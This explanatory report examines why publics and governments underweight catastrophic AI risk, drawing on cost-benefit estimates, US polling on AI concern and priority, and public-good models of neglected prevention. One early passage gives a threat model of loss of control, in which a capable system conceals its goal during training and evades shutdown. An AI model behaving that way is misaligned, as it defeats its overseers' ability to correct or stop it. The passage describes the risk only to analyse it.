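# Why publics and institutions underweight distant catastrophic risks from AI

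## What underweighting a risk means, and how it could be shown

A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the collapse of a society, with human extinction as the extreme case. Many researchers and the heads of several leading companies think that artificial intelligence (AI) carries such a risk. Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could threaten human survival, yet almost none name it as the country's main problem, and governments have mostly acted after incidents. One explanation is that publics and institutions underweight the risk, meaning they give it less attention or money than its probability, size and preventability would justify on a stated standard. Some researchers think instead that the public's priorities are about right. Choosing between these views requires saying what the right weight would be.

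The dangers at issue are misuse and loss of control. In misuse, a person or group uses a capable AI system to make a weapon. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, gave the example of an AI-engineered virus in an interview with Gilson (2026). In loss of control, an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and people cannot stop it. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe how this could happen. Developers train a system by scoring its outputs, but the score only approximates what they want. One model trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level kept running to the right after researchers moved the coin. Developers have so far been able to shut down or retrain systems like this. A much more capable system could learn that a shutdown would defeat its goal, perform well in training while concealing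 that goal, and act on it once people could no longer respond.

### Belief, value, rank and action

People can underweight a risk at any of four steps: judging whether it is real, putting a value on averting it, ranking it against other issues, and acting on it.

At the belief step, surveys usually measure concern, meaning how worried people say they are about a risk. This is an imperfect guide to belief, since people can worry a lot about an event they think is improbable. Psychologists also study probability weighting, which means treating a chance as larger or smaller than it is when making a decision. They study psychological distance too, which is how far off something feels in time, place, social closeness or likelihood. A related idea is construal level, which is how abstractly or concretely a person thinks about something. Someone who thinks of an AI disaster only in the abstract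 may agree that it is possible and give it no further thought.

People can estimate a risk accurately and still misjudge how much preventing it is worth. Temporal discounting means valuing a gain or harm less because it comes later, and the discount rate is how much value is lost per year. A person with a high discount rate will pay little to prevent a disaster in 2060, whatever its odds. Scope insensitivity means placing nearly the same value on preventing a harm however many people it would hurt.

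An issue's rank depends on its salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind and how much weight people give it against other issues when they set priorities or vote. Someone can be very worried about AI when a pollster raises the subject and still not think of it when voting.

Action covers votes, laws and budgets. Governments can spend on prevention, which averts or softens a disaster, or on relief, which helps victims afterwards. Voters may reward the two differently. Long-term policies also have to survive changes of government. A commitment device is a rule, fund or delegated authority that makes it harder for later decision-makers to drop such a policy.

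Remedies differ from step to step. Telling people that a risk exists will change little if they already believe it does but rank it below the price of food.

### A standard of comparison

Cost-benefit analysis supplies a standard. The weight that a protective measure deserves is a product of four factors:

weight = probability × loss × discount factor × share of the risk that the measure removes

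The probability is the chance of the event over some period if nobody takes the measure. The discount factor is 1/(1 + d)^t, where d is the discount rate and t is the number of years until the harm. The last factor stands for preventability, so a disaster that nobody can do anything about gets a weight of zero, however likely it is. If the product is larger than the cost and nobody pays for the measure, then by this standard people are underweighting the risk.

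Suppose an event has a 1% chance of killing all 330 million Americans, and a program would cut that chance to 0.9%. The program would save 330,000 lives in expectation. US agencies price such savings with the "value of a statistical life", which they infer mainly from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,300 more for an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they accept $13 million for one expected death. At $13 million per life, the program is worth about $4.3 trillion, roughly 14% of a year's US output. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives an official figure of $13.2 million for 2023 and $14.2 million for 2025. At the 2025 figure, the program is worth about $4.7 trillion.

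These totals assume that the harm is imminent. US regulators have used discount rates between 2% and 7% a year. If the event is ten years away, the $4.3 trillion shrinks to $3.2 trillion at 3% and to $2.2 trillion at 7%. At thirty years the figures are $1.8 trillion and $0.6 trillion. Probability matters more than the discount rate or the timing, because expert opinion about it varies so widely. Someone who puts the chance at 0.01% instead of 1% gets a total of $43 billion.

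### What economists conclude from such sums

Shulman and Thornley did a calculation of this kind for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which gives each American at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in it. They chose assumptions that lower the estimated benefit of prevention: a package of measures reduces the risk by only 0.1 percentage points over a decade, a life is worth $7 million, the discount rate is 7%, and all the costs fall at the start and all the benefits at the end. The benefit is still $646 billion, and they put the cost below $400 billion. With a 0.5-point reduction, $11.8 million per life and a 3% rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. About 80% of the American life-years saved would go to people already alive, so the argument does not depend on longtermism, the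 view that the long-run future of humanity matters enormously, which many people do not share.

The calculation is less informative about AI than about pandemics, because at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemize goes to AI safety and governance. Most of the rest goes to biological defenses, such as vaccines and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens. The 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is also a judgment. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their most cautious inputs, the package is worth its cost only if the true reduction is at least about 0.06 percentage points.

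Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, considered AI alone. In his model a representative person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of about ten years, at the end of which there is a one-time chance of extinction. Safety spending lowers that chance, with diminishing returns. If s is the best share of income to spend on safety, then

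s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × extinction risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk for each 1% rise in spending, and the value of remaining life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones first uses what he regards as low values, an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180, and gets a best level of spending of 1.8% of GDP. His fuller baseline keeps the 1% risk but assumes that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP in every year of the period. This calculation places no value on future generations.

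Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges, including an extinction risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP, now more than $310 billion a year, in 65% of the runs, and zero in 33%. The zeros occur when the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% makes optimal spending zero. A skeptic can therefore accept Jones's method and still reject the conclusion.

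Jones takes encouragement from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questions the parallel in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He argues that Covid had identifiable deaths and well-defined costs, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect that pace too.

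### How likely, and how soon

No one can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past frequencies, so analysts rely on judgment. Among the estimates that Shulman and Thornley collect, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over a century, based on a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a decade, the same as Jones's baseline. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, estimated more than 10% before 2070. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% or 10% depending on the question, and the averages were above 10%. The AI scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance below that of an asteroid strike, which New Humanist takes to mean well under 1%.

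The median doubles with the wording, so it is a weak basis for a precise calculation. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the scenarios left unclear what the imagined AI could do and when. The article also reported that AI Impacts had received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most researchers consider the danger a concern. The answers show that a chance of several percent is an ordinary opinion among people who publish on AI, but not that the opinion is correct.

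Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have become much shorter. In a 2022 survey, the combined forecast of machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2059. The forecasts of 2026 mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). By October he said two to three. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, warns that outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

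His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower bar, "minimal AGI", for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Legg sees even odds of reaching it by 2028, with full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September that AGI had already arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither specified a definition or a test.

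Executives have commercial reasons to promise fast progress, but their recent forecasts have been fairly accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. The general public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had expected much slower progress than occurred. AI experts also underestimated progress, though by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, which is uncertain, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine.

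AGI could arrive without any catastrophe, or long before one. But if the dangerous period begins within a few years, its timing gives little reason to neglect it. Even a 7% annual discount rate reduces the weight of a harm three years away by only about 18%. "Distant" would then describe how the risk feels to people more than when it might occur.

### The case that low priority is correct

If LeCun is right about the probability, a voter who ranks extinction by AI below housing costs is not making a mistake, and there is no underweighting to explain. Even in Jones's own model, optimal spending is zero at a risk of 0.1% with the other baseline inputs unchanged.

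Another objection is that nobody knows the probability and that planning around a guess is unwise. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that unknowns multiply the further ahead one forecasts, so debate should stay with near-term developments and real problems. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, add that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. But not knowing the odds does not by itself justify a low weight. Lashkari notes that economists can model aversion to ambiguity as planning for the worst probability in the plausible range, which makes uncertainty a reason to spend more. That rule is also flawed, because there are more imaginable dangers than any budget could cover.

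The most common objection is that AI is already doing harm, and that talk of extinction gets in the way of addressing it. An editorial in Nature argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation. It also argued that talk of extinction lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named the broader position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. O'Donovan and colleagues also use "normal" to mean a technology whose dangers lie mainly in how people deploy it, as opposed to a potential superintelligence.

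The best evidence that many AI researchers share this outlook comes from a survey of 4,260 of them in June and July 2024, which included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk and 4.0% alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people intend. Malicious use accounted for 10.6%, misuse for 9.9% and misinformation for 8.8%. Researchers and the British public chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. This is evidence against the idea that the public neglects extinction only because it doesn't understand the technology. The public was also more pessimistic than researchers, with 28% saying that the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, compared with 9% of researchers.

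The 3.4% is weak evidence of how seriously researchers take the risk, because someone could believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation as the main worry. Such a researcher might be an example of underweighting. The categories also overlap, because some of the malicious use that respondents had in mind may involve weapons. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says that the figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment. Only about 5% of the 99,516 people invited completed the survey. Tech Brew (2025) pointed out that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Among the 51% of respondents who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named extinction or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not, so the results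 might well differ after the progress of the past two years.

A Brookings commentary took a middle position, arguing that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks but need to understand the existential threat as systems approach human-level generality. This is compatible with the cost-benefit argument, which gives an amount to spend and does not require anyone to make AI their top priority. Hassabis expects AGI soon and takes its risks seriously, yet he opposes legislation before people understand the technology, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". The absence of a law therefore does not, by itself, show whether people are indifferent to the risk or share his view.

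### What each kind of evidence can establish

Polls are the most direct evidence of what people believe about AI risk and how they rank it against other concerns. When questions are repeated, polls can show that people worry about AI, that few put it first, and whether either is changing. But they cannot show that the ranking is wrong, because that depends on how probable the risk is and what can be done about it, which polls do not measure.

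Economic and political models show what would follow from stated assumptions, for example that voters see relief but not prevention. A model can show that sensible people could collectively neglect a risk that each of them takes seriously, but data are needed to tell whether they do so for that reason.

Experiments are better at finding causes. In a survey experiment, respondents randomly receive different information or wording, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to what they were shown. Laboratory studies of delay, small probabilities and large losses work the same way. But the stakes are usually small sums or imaginary disasters, so how people discount a delayed payment may be a poor guide to how they treat a threat to everyone alive.

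Elections have real stakes, and researchers can compare votes in places where governments did and did not spend on protection against floods or storms. But these places differ in many other ways, and floods and storms recur, unlike extinction. Where prevention works, voters may also have no disaster to remember.

Institutional records, such as budgets, minutes and inquiry reports, are the best source on what institutions did. They can show who knew about a danger, when they knew, and how long they took to respond. They are less reliable on whether a delay was unreasonable, because officials may have weighed a warning carefully and rejected it. The available cases are also a skewed sample, because inquiries follow disasters and few people investigate an agency that ignored a warning and turned out to be right.

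## What polls show: wide concern about AI, low priority

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask about it, but only about one in a hundred mentions technology when asked to name the country's biggest problem. Pollsters usually measure concern with closed questions, which name an issue and offer a fixed set of answers. They often measure salience with open questions, which people answer in their own words, so an issue registers only if it comes to mind.

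### Concern when the question names AI

The most direct recent question about human survival comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults published on September 30. It asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Of those polled, 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

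The London firm Public First ran Politico's poll online on September 13–15 with 2,064 adults. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

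All three polls were taken within the same few weeks, soon after warnings about rogue AI agents and while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for a slowdown, so they may have measured worry near a peak. Opinion about the pace of AI has been steadier. Four pollsters asked about it during 2026, with results in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, a July survey by YouGov for The Economist, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which covers a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC (AP-NORC).

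| Poll | When | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Blue Rose Research | early 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% |
| YouGov | July 2026 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, in Fortune | October 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share who say "too fast" was almost the same in October as in February. Republicans are less likely than Democrats to say it, but about half of them do in the AP-NORC poll and 56% do in YouGov's.

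### The harms people put first

Quinnipiac also asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. This suggests that only a third of the public worries more about loss of control, which dominates much expert discussion, than about misuse. People who chose misuse may still be worried about large harms, since misuse could include an engineered pandemic.

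Jobs are the most common worry about AI in everyday life. Quinnipiac University's March poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reached 1,397 adults by calling random landline and cell numbers. It found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. In the AP-NORC poll, where people rated each goal separately, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said so of protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed, put the loss of jobs first. He also brought up the killer robots of the *Terminator* films and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

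AI also ranked low among possible causes of extinction, at least in 2023. That April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization, asked 2,444 US adults online to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and weighted the answers to match the population. Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change. Only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose an asteroid impact. Rethink Priorities published the poll on a forum of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as a leading threat, so its audience would not have wanted such a low figure.

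### Priority when people set the list

Every month Gallup asks about 1,000 American adults to name the most important problem facing the country, allowing more than one answer, and sorts the answers into categories. In September 2026, 1% gave an answer in the category "Advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). The share was no higher in any earlier month of the year, including January and February, for which Gallup (2026) gives the figures. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation, 11% the economy in general, 10% immigration and 7% war in the Middle East.

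Other open-ended questions had similar results. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered voters on October 10–12, "What do you think is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" Inflation led with 22%, followed by presidential leadership with 14% and the economy with 12%. None of YouGov's 17 categories is for AI, and answers that fit no other category totaled 2%. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) let people name up to five priorities for the government in the coming year, and the answers still clustered on familiar subjects, with 71% mentioning an economic policy issue and 44% mentioning immigration.

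AI also ranks low in polls that measure priority in other ways. In early 2026, it ranked 29th of 39 issues in Blue Rose Research's online panel surveys of several thousand people each, though it had gained more in importance over the year than any other issue. Blue Rose tests political messages, and in the slides that report this ranking, it also estimates how much videos about AI increase support for Democrats. Its advice to treat AI as part of the cost-of-living crisis is campaign advice, so the ranking deserves more trust than the commentary.

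The most useful poll for this question measured both belief in the risk and the priority given to AI among the same people. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

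These numbers imply that only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. That is about 7% of the voters who expected extinction, compared with 6% of voters overall who made AI a priority. The figures are rounded and the true gap could be somewhat larger, but expecting extinction seems to make a voter hardly more likely to treat AI as a top issue. Most voters who listed AI did not think extinction likely, so they presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

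The midterm elections of November 2026 followed the same pattern. A week before the vote, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. On election day, about four in ten voters told the AP Voter Poll that the economy was the most important issue and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026). That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined.

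CBS News (2026) reported from its exit polls that data centers were an issue in Ohio's Senate race, and that people who opposed building them in their community voted for the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, who won. This is thin evidence that AI moved votes, because people who already preferred Brown may also have been more likely to oppose data centers. It is even weaker evidence of concern about extinction, since opponents of a local data center in Quinnipiac's March poll mostly cited electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%).

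Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be a top issue for voters in the midterms. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey, asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, and 6% chose AI and data centers. The staff were judging voters' priorities and may themselves have ranked AI higher. But if they believe voters will not reward work on AI, the legislators they work for have less reason to spend time on it.

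People outside the United States probably also give AI low priority, although the evidence is less direct. Gallup put its open question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025. The top answers worldwide were the economy, work, governance and safety, according to Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026). Americans named politics first, as did people in only eight other countries, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Gallup concluded that people's daily experiences shape what they name. In Britain, O'Donovan and colleagues found that when choosing from a list, the public most often picked nearer harms such as disinformation.

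### Why the form of the question changes the answer

A closed question can prompt a worry that the respondent did not already have. Someone who has never thought about AI and human survival can still answer Quinnipiac's question, and "somewhat concerned" is a natural reply to any mention of extinction. In a small example from Blue Rose's polling, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about such a loss for any reason. The first figure should not be larger, because the second question includes jobs lost to AI. The most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the danger easier to picture, though the four-point gap could also be partly chance.

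The word "concerned" is vague. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could use it to mean that an event is probable, that it would be terrible, or that thinking about it makes them anxious. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 2% chance may well be very concerned about it. That concern would be reasonable by the cost-benefit calculations of Jones and of Shulman and Thornley, and it would not require the person to rank AI above inflation.

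When Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worry in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said only a little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot. Earlier that year, a YouGov poll found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. The two questions cover different harms and different kinds of worry, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many people who call themselves concerned do not dwell on the subject.

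Changing how a poll describes AI can reverse its result. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked about "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% expected more good than harm from AI, while 41% expected more harm. Three months later Rethink Priorities found 48% expecting more good and 31% more harm. Rethink Priorities could not identify the cause of the difference but suspected that Monmouth's phrase had led people to imagine hostile machines. Monmouth's sample was also smaller, at 805. Blue Rose found 18% were optimistic when it asked about AI's long-term impact on society, and 44% when it asked about its future development.

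Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Politico's poll contrasted pausing development with continuing it, and 48% chose a pause while 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety. CBS News likewise reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Politico's 48% therefore probably overstates support for halting AI.

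Open questions have the opposite weakness. They are about problems facing the country today, so a person who expects a disaster in 2040 could answer "inflation" without contradiction. The results also depend on how the pollster sorts the answers. Gallup's technology category could include complaints about smartphones or social media, and could miss people who express their worry about AI as a worry about jobs. The last problem probably doesn't matter much, because in September only 1% named unemployment or jobs. Even if all of them had AI in mind, the total for AI would be about 2%.

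How highly people rank an issue also depends on what else worries them. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported in October that inflation had been the leading issue for four years and had never been more important to Americans. In Gallup's long series, the share naming any economic problem rose from 25% in September 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the financial crisis. It fell from 39% to 20% between early September and mid-October 2001, although the economy was not recovering, because the September 11 attacks had given people something else to name.

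Other catastrophic risks also rank low on this question. In September 2026, the environment, including climate change, received 1%, the same as technology, and diseases and viruses received less than half a percent. Yet climate change ranked second among likely causes of extinction in the 2023 poll. A complete explanation of AI's low salience should therefore account for these risks too, not only for features of AI such as its novelty.

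### The trend since 2023

The best evidence of change comes from one question that Quinnipiac has repeated. In April 2025, 44% of Americans expected AI to be mostly harmful in their daily lives, and 38% expected it to be mostly good. By March 2026 the split was 55% to 34%. It was essentially unchanged in September, at 53% to 34%, even though that poll followed the warnings about rogue agents. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of employed people concerned that AI would make their own jobs obsolete rose from 21% to 30%, and the share of all adults saying that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%.

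Concern about extinction has probably risen as well. In the 2023 YouGov poll, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might "end the human race". In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that AI might "threaten human survival". Part of the rise may come from this milder wording, and the pollsters are also different.

Belief that extinction is likely is harder to track. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 17% of respondents called extinction by AI very likely and 27% somewhat likely. Rethink Priorities included a time limit in its question the same month and got lower numbers, with 9% thinking extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50 years. The Argument's 2026 poll found 27%, which is below YouGov's combined 44% and slightly above Rethink Priorities' 50-year figure. Wording affects the results as much as any plausible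 change in opinion over three years would, so these polls cannot show whether the belief has spread.

The share of people who name technology as the country's main problem in Gallup's polling has stayed at or near zero throughout 2026. This is consistent with Blue Rose's finding that AI rose faster than any other issue, because an issue can climb several places near the bottom of a list of 39 without coming to mind when someone asks about the main problem.

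### Is the worry only cheap talk?

Survey respondents face no consequences for saying that AI might end humanity. Some answers may be what Rethink Priorities calls pseudo-opinions, which people make up on the spot when asked about something unfamiliar. If most of the reported worry were like this, the gap between concern and priority would need little explanation, because most of the people who reported worry would not actually believe that AI might end humanity.

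Some of the numbers look implausible as considered beliefs. If 17% of Americans were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, and expected it soon, far more than 1% should be naming it as a national problem. But Politico's question set no date, and a person could be almost certain of something several centuries off. The other answers also change with wording and time limits. This suggests that few people have settled on a probability, so it would be a mistake to read these percentages as the public's forecast.

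The direction of public opinion varies much less across polls than the exact percentages do. Majorities or near-majorities say AI is moving too fast, whether polled by phone or online, in February or October, and among both Democrats and Republicans. People's answers are also consistent across questions. Rethink Priorities found that respondents who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely, or who worried more, were more inclined to support a pause on some kinds of AI research. Random answers would not produce this pattern, although a general dislike of technology could.

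Worry about AI does not seem to come from ignorance, at least judging by how much people say they know. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 people in February and March and found that heavy users of AI were less negative about it than light users or non-users. Even so, 34% of heavy users held negative views and 23% positive ones.

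Rethink Priorities also tested whether people misreported their views to make a good impression. It asked respondents what share of Americans they thought would call extinction by AI within 10 years at least moderately likely, since people have less reason to misreport what others think. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, both above the 9% who gave that answer themselves. If anything, this suggests that people understated their own worry, perhaps for fear of seeming unhinged. But they may equally have overestimated the worry of others, and Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

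A stricter test is whether people would give something up for AI safety. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. But most respondents would not feel that slowdown as a personal loss, and those who already think AI is moving too fast would welcome it. No poll cited here asked people to give up money or another policy they care about. Basing a vote on AI would come closest to such a sacrifice, and very few people seem to have done so.

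The worry is therefore probably sincere, but most people don't hold it strongly. The hardest voters to explain are the quarter in The Argument's poll who expected extinction but left AI out of their top two issues. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for them until they see it in their own lives, and compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it.

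Some of these voters may have better reasons. They may expect extinction to be far off, or think, like Theusch, that nothing they do will affect it. They may also see no way to vote on it, since few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage in handling AI. A voter who sees no difference between the candidates on AI has good reason to vote on food prices, even if they take the risk of extinction seriously.

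## Economic and political models of neglected prevention

Economists and political scientists have several models in which everyone understands a danger and wants to avoid it, but society still does too little to prevent it.

### Prevention as a public good

A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use of it doesn't reduce what is left for others. Averting a global catastrophe fits this definition, since a country that spends nothing on it gets the same protection as those that paid.

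Suppose a safety program would avert a catastrophe threatening two countries, A and B. The program costs 6 and is worth 10 to each country, in, say, hundreds of billions of dollars. If both pay, they split the cost. The table gives each country's gain compared with having no program, with A's listed first.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 7, 7 | 4, 10 |
| A does not pay | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

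Each country would rather pay for the whole program, for a payoff of 4, than go without it, for a payoff of 0. But each does best when only the other pays, for a payoff of 10, so each has a reason to hold out. If both pay, each gets 7. If B pays with probability q, A can therefore expect 7q + 4(1 − q) from paying and 10q from holding out, which are equal when q is 4/7. If both countries pay with that probability, nobody pays in (3/7)² of cases, or about 18%, even though both want the program.

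The result is worse if the program is worth only 5 to each country. Each would still gain 2 if they shared the cost, but a country that paid alone would lose 1. A now does better by not paying, whether or not B pays, since it gets 5 instead of 2 if B pays and 0 instead of −1 if B refuses. B is in the same position, so neither pays. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It has the same structure as the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared pasture or fishery because each gains by using more of it.

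Extinction risk may not be a tragedy of the commons. A commenter in the online discussion *X risks are a tragedies of the commons* argues that a country or person who prevents extinction still comes out far ahead when nobody else helps, whereas someone who uses a common pasture sparingly among greedy neighbors usually loses. Shulman and Thornley's figures support this for the United States. Even on their cautious assumptions, the benefits to Americans alone would justify the country paying the whole cost itself. If they are right, the public-good model can't explain why it doesn't, unless Americans expect others to pay. The model can still explain why countries stop spending too early, since each ignores the people abroad whom further spending would protect.

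Slowing AI down differs from buying vaccines because one country cannot do it on everyone's behalf. Angle's *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) distinguishes risks such as climate change, where almost everyone must act together, from "wildfire" risks, which one person or group can set off. If any leading developer could cause a catastrophe, restraint by one country protects nobody unless the others hold back too. Suppose each country loses 6 by holding back and gains 10 in return only if both do so. If both slow down, each comes out 4 ahead, and neither has a reason to cheat as long as it trusts the other. But if racing ahead alone would bring a commercial or military lead worth more than 4, each country does better by cheating, and the two are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

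A few companies and states would bear most of the cost of slowing down, while people everywhere would share the benefit. This model implies that these companies and states will call for a general slowdown more readily than they will slow down alone. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown in September 2026, which fits the model, but simple alarm could also explain it.

The biggest difficulty for the model is that governments also seem to neglect domestic dangers, where there are no other countries to wait for. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, report that the US federal government spends at least twice as much on disaster relief as on prevention, and by some estimates fifteen times as much, although experts consider prevention the better value.

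### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thinks that tragedies of the commons are an easier problem than rare catastrophes. People can see a fishery shrinking, and societies can learn through experience to act together, according to CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a summary of one of his lectures. A catastrophe that happens once, or never, offers no such lessons. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, gives three reasons why people neglect rare extreme risks. The first, which he calls unavailability, is that no past example comes readily to mind. The second, mass numbing, is that concern does not keep pace with the number of potential victims. The third, underdeterrence, is that the threat of punishment or lawsuits does little to restrain someone whose mistake could destroy the courts as well.

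Even people who judge risks perfectly would be underdeterred, because a company can lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of killing everyone in the United States, its expected loss is $10 billion. The expected loss to Americans, at $13 million per life, is $43 trillion. The company's managers would die too, which gives them a personal incentive to be careful, but liability law adds little to that incentive.

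Wiener's account relies partly on psychological errors, namely unavailability and mass numbing, but his point about learning does not. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, said in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that the shocks economists usually study, such as recessions and wars, are followed by recovery. A government that learns from its mistakes can get by with too little prevention before such shocks, but not before an extinction.

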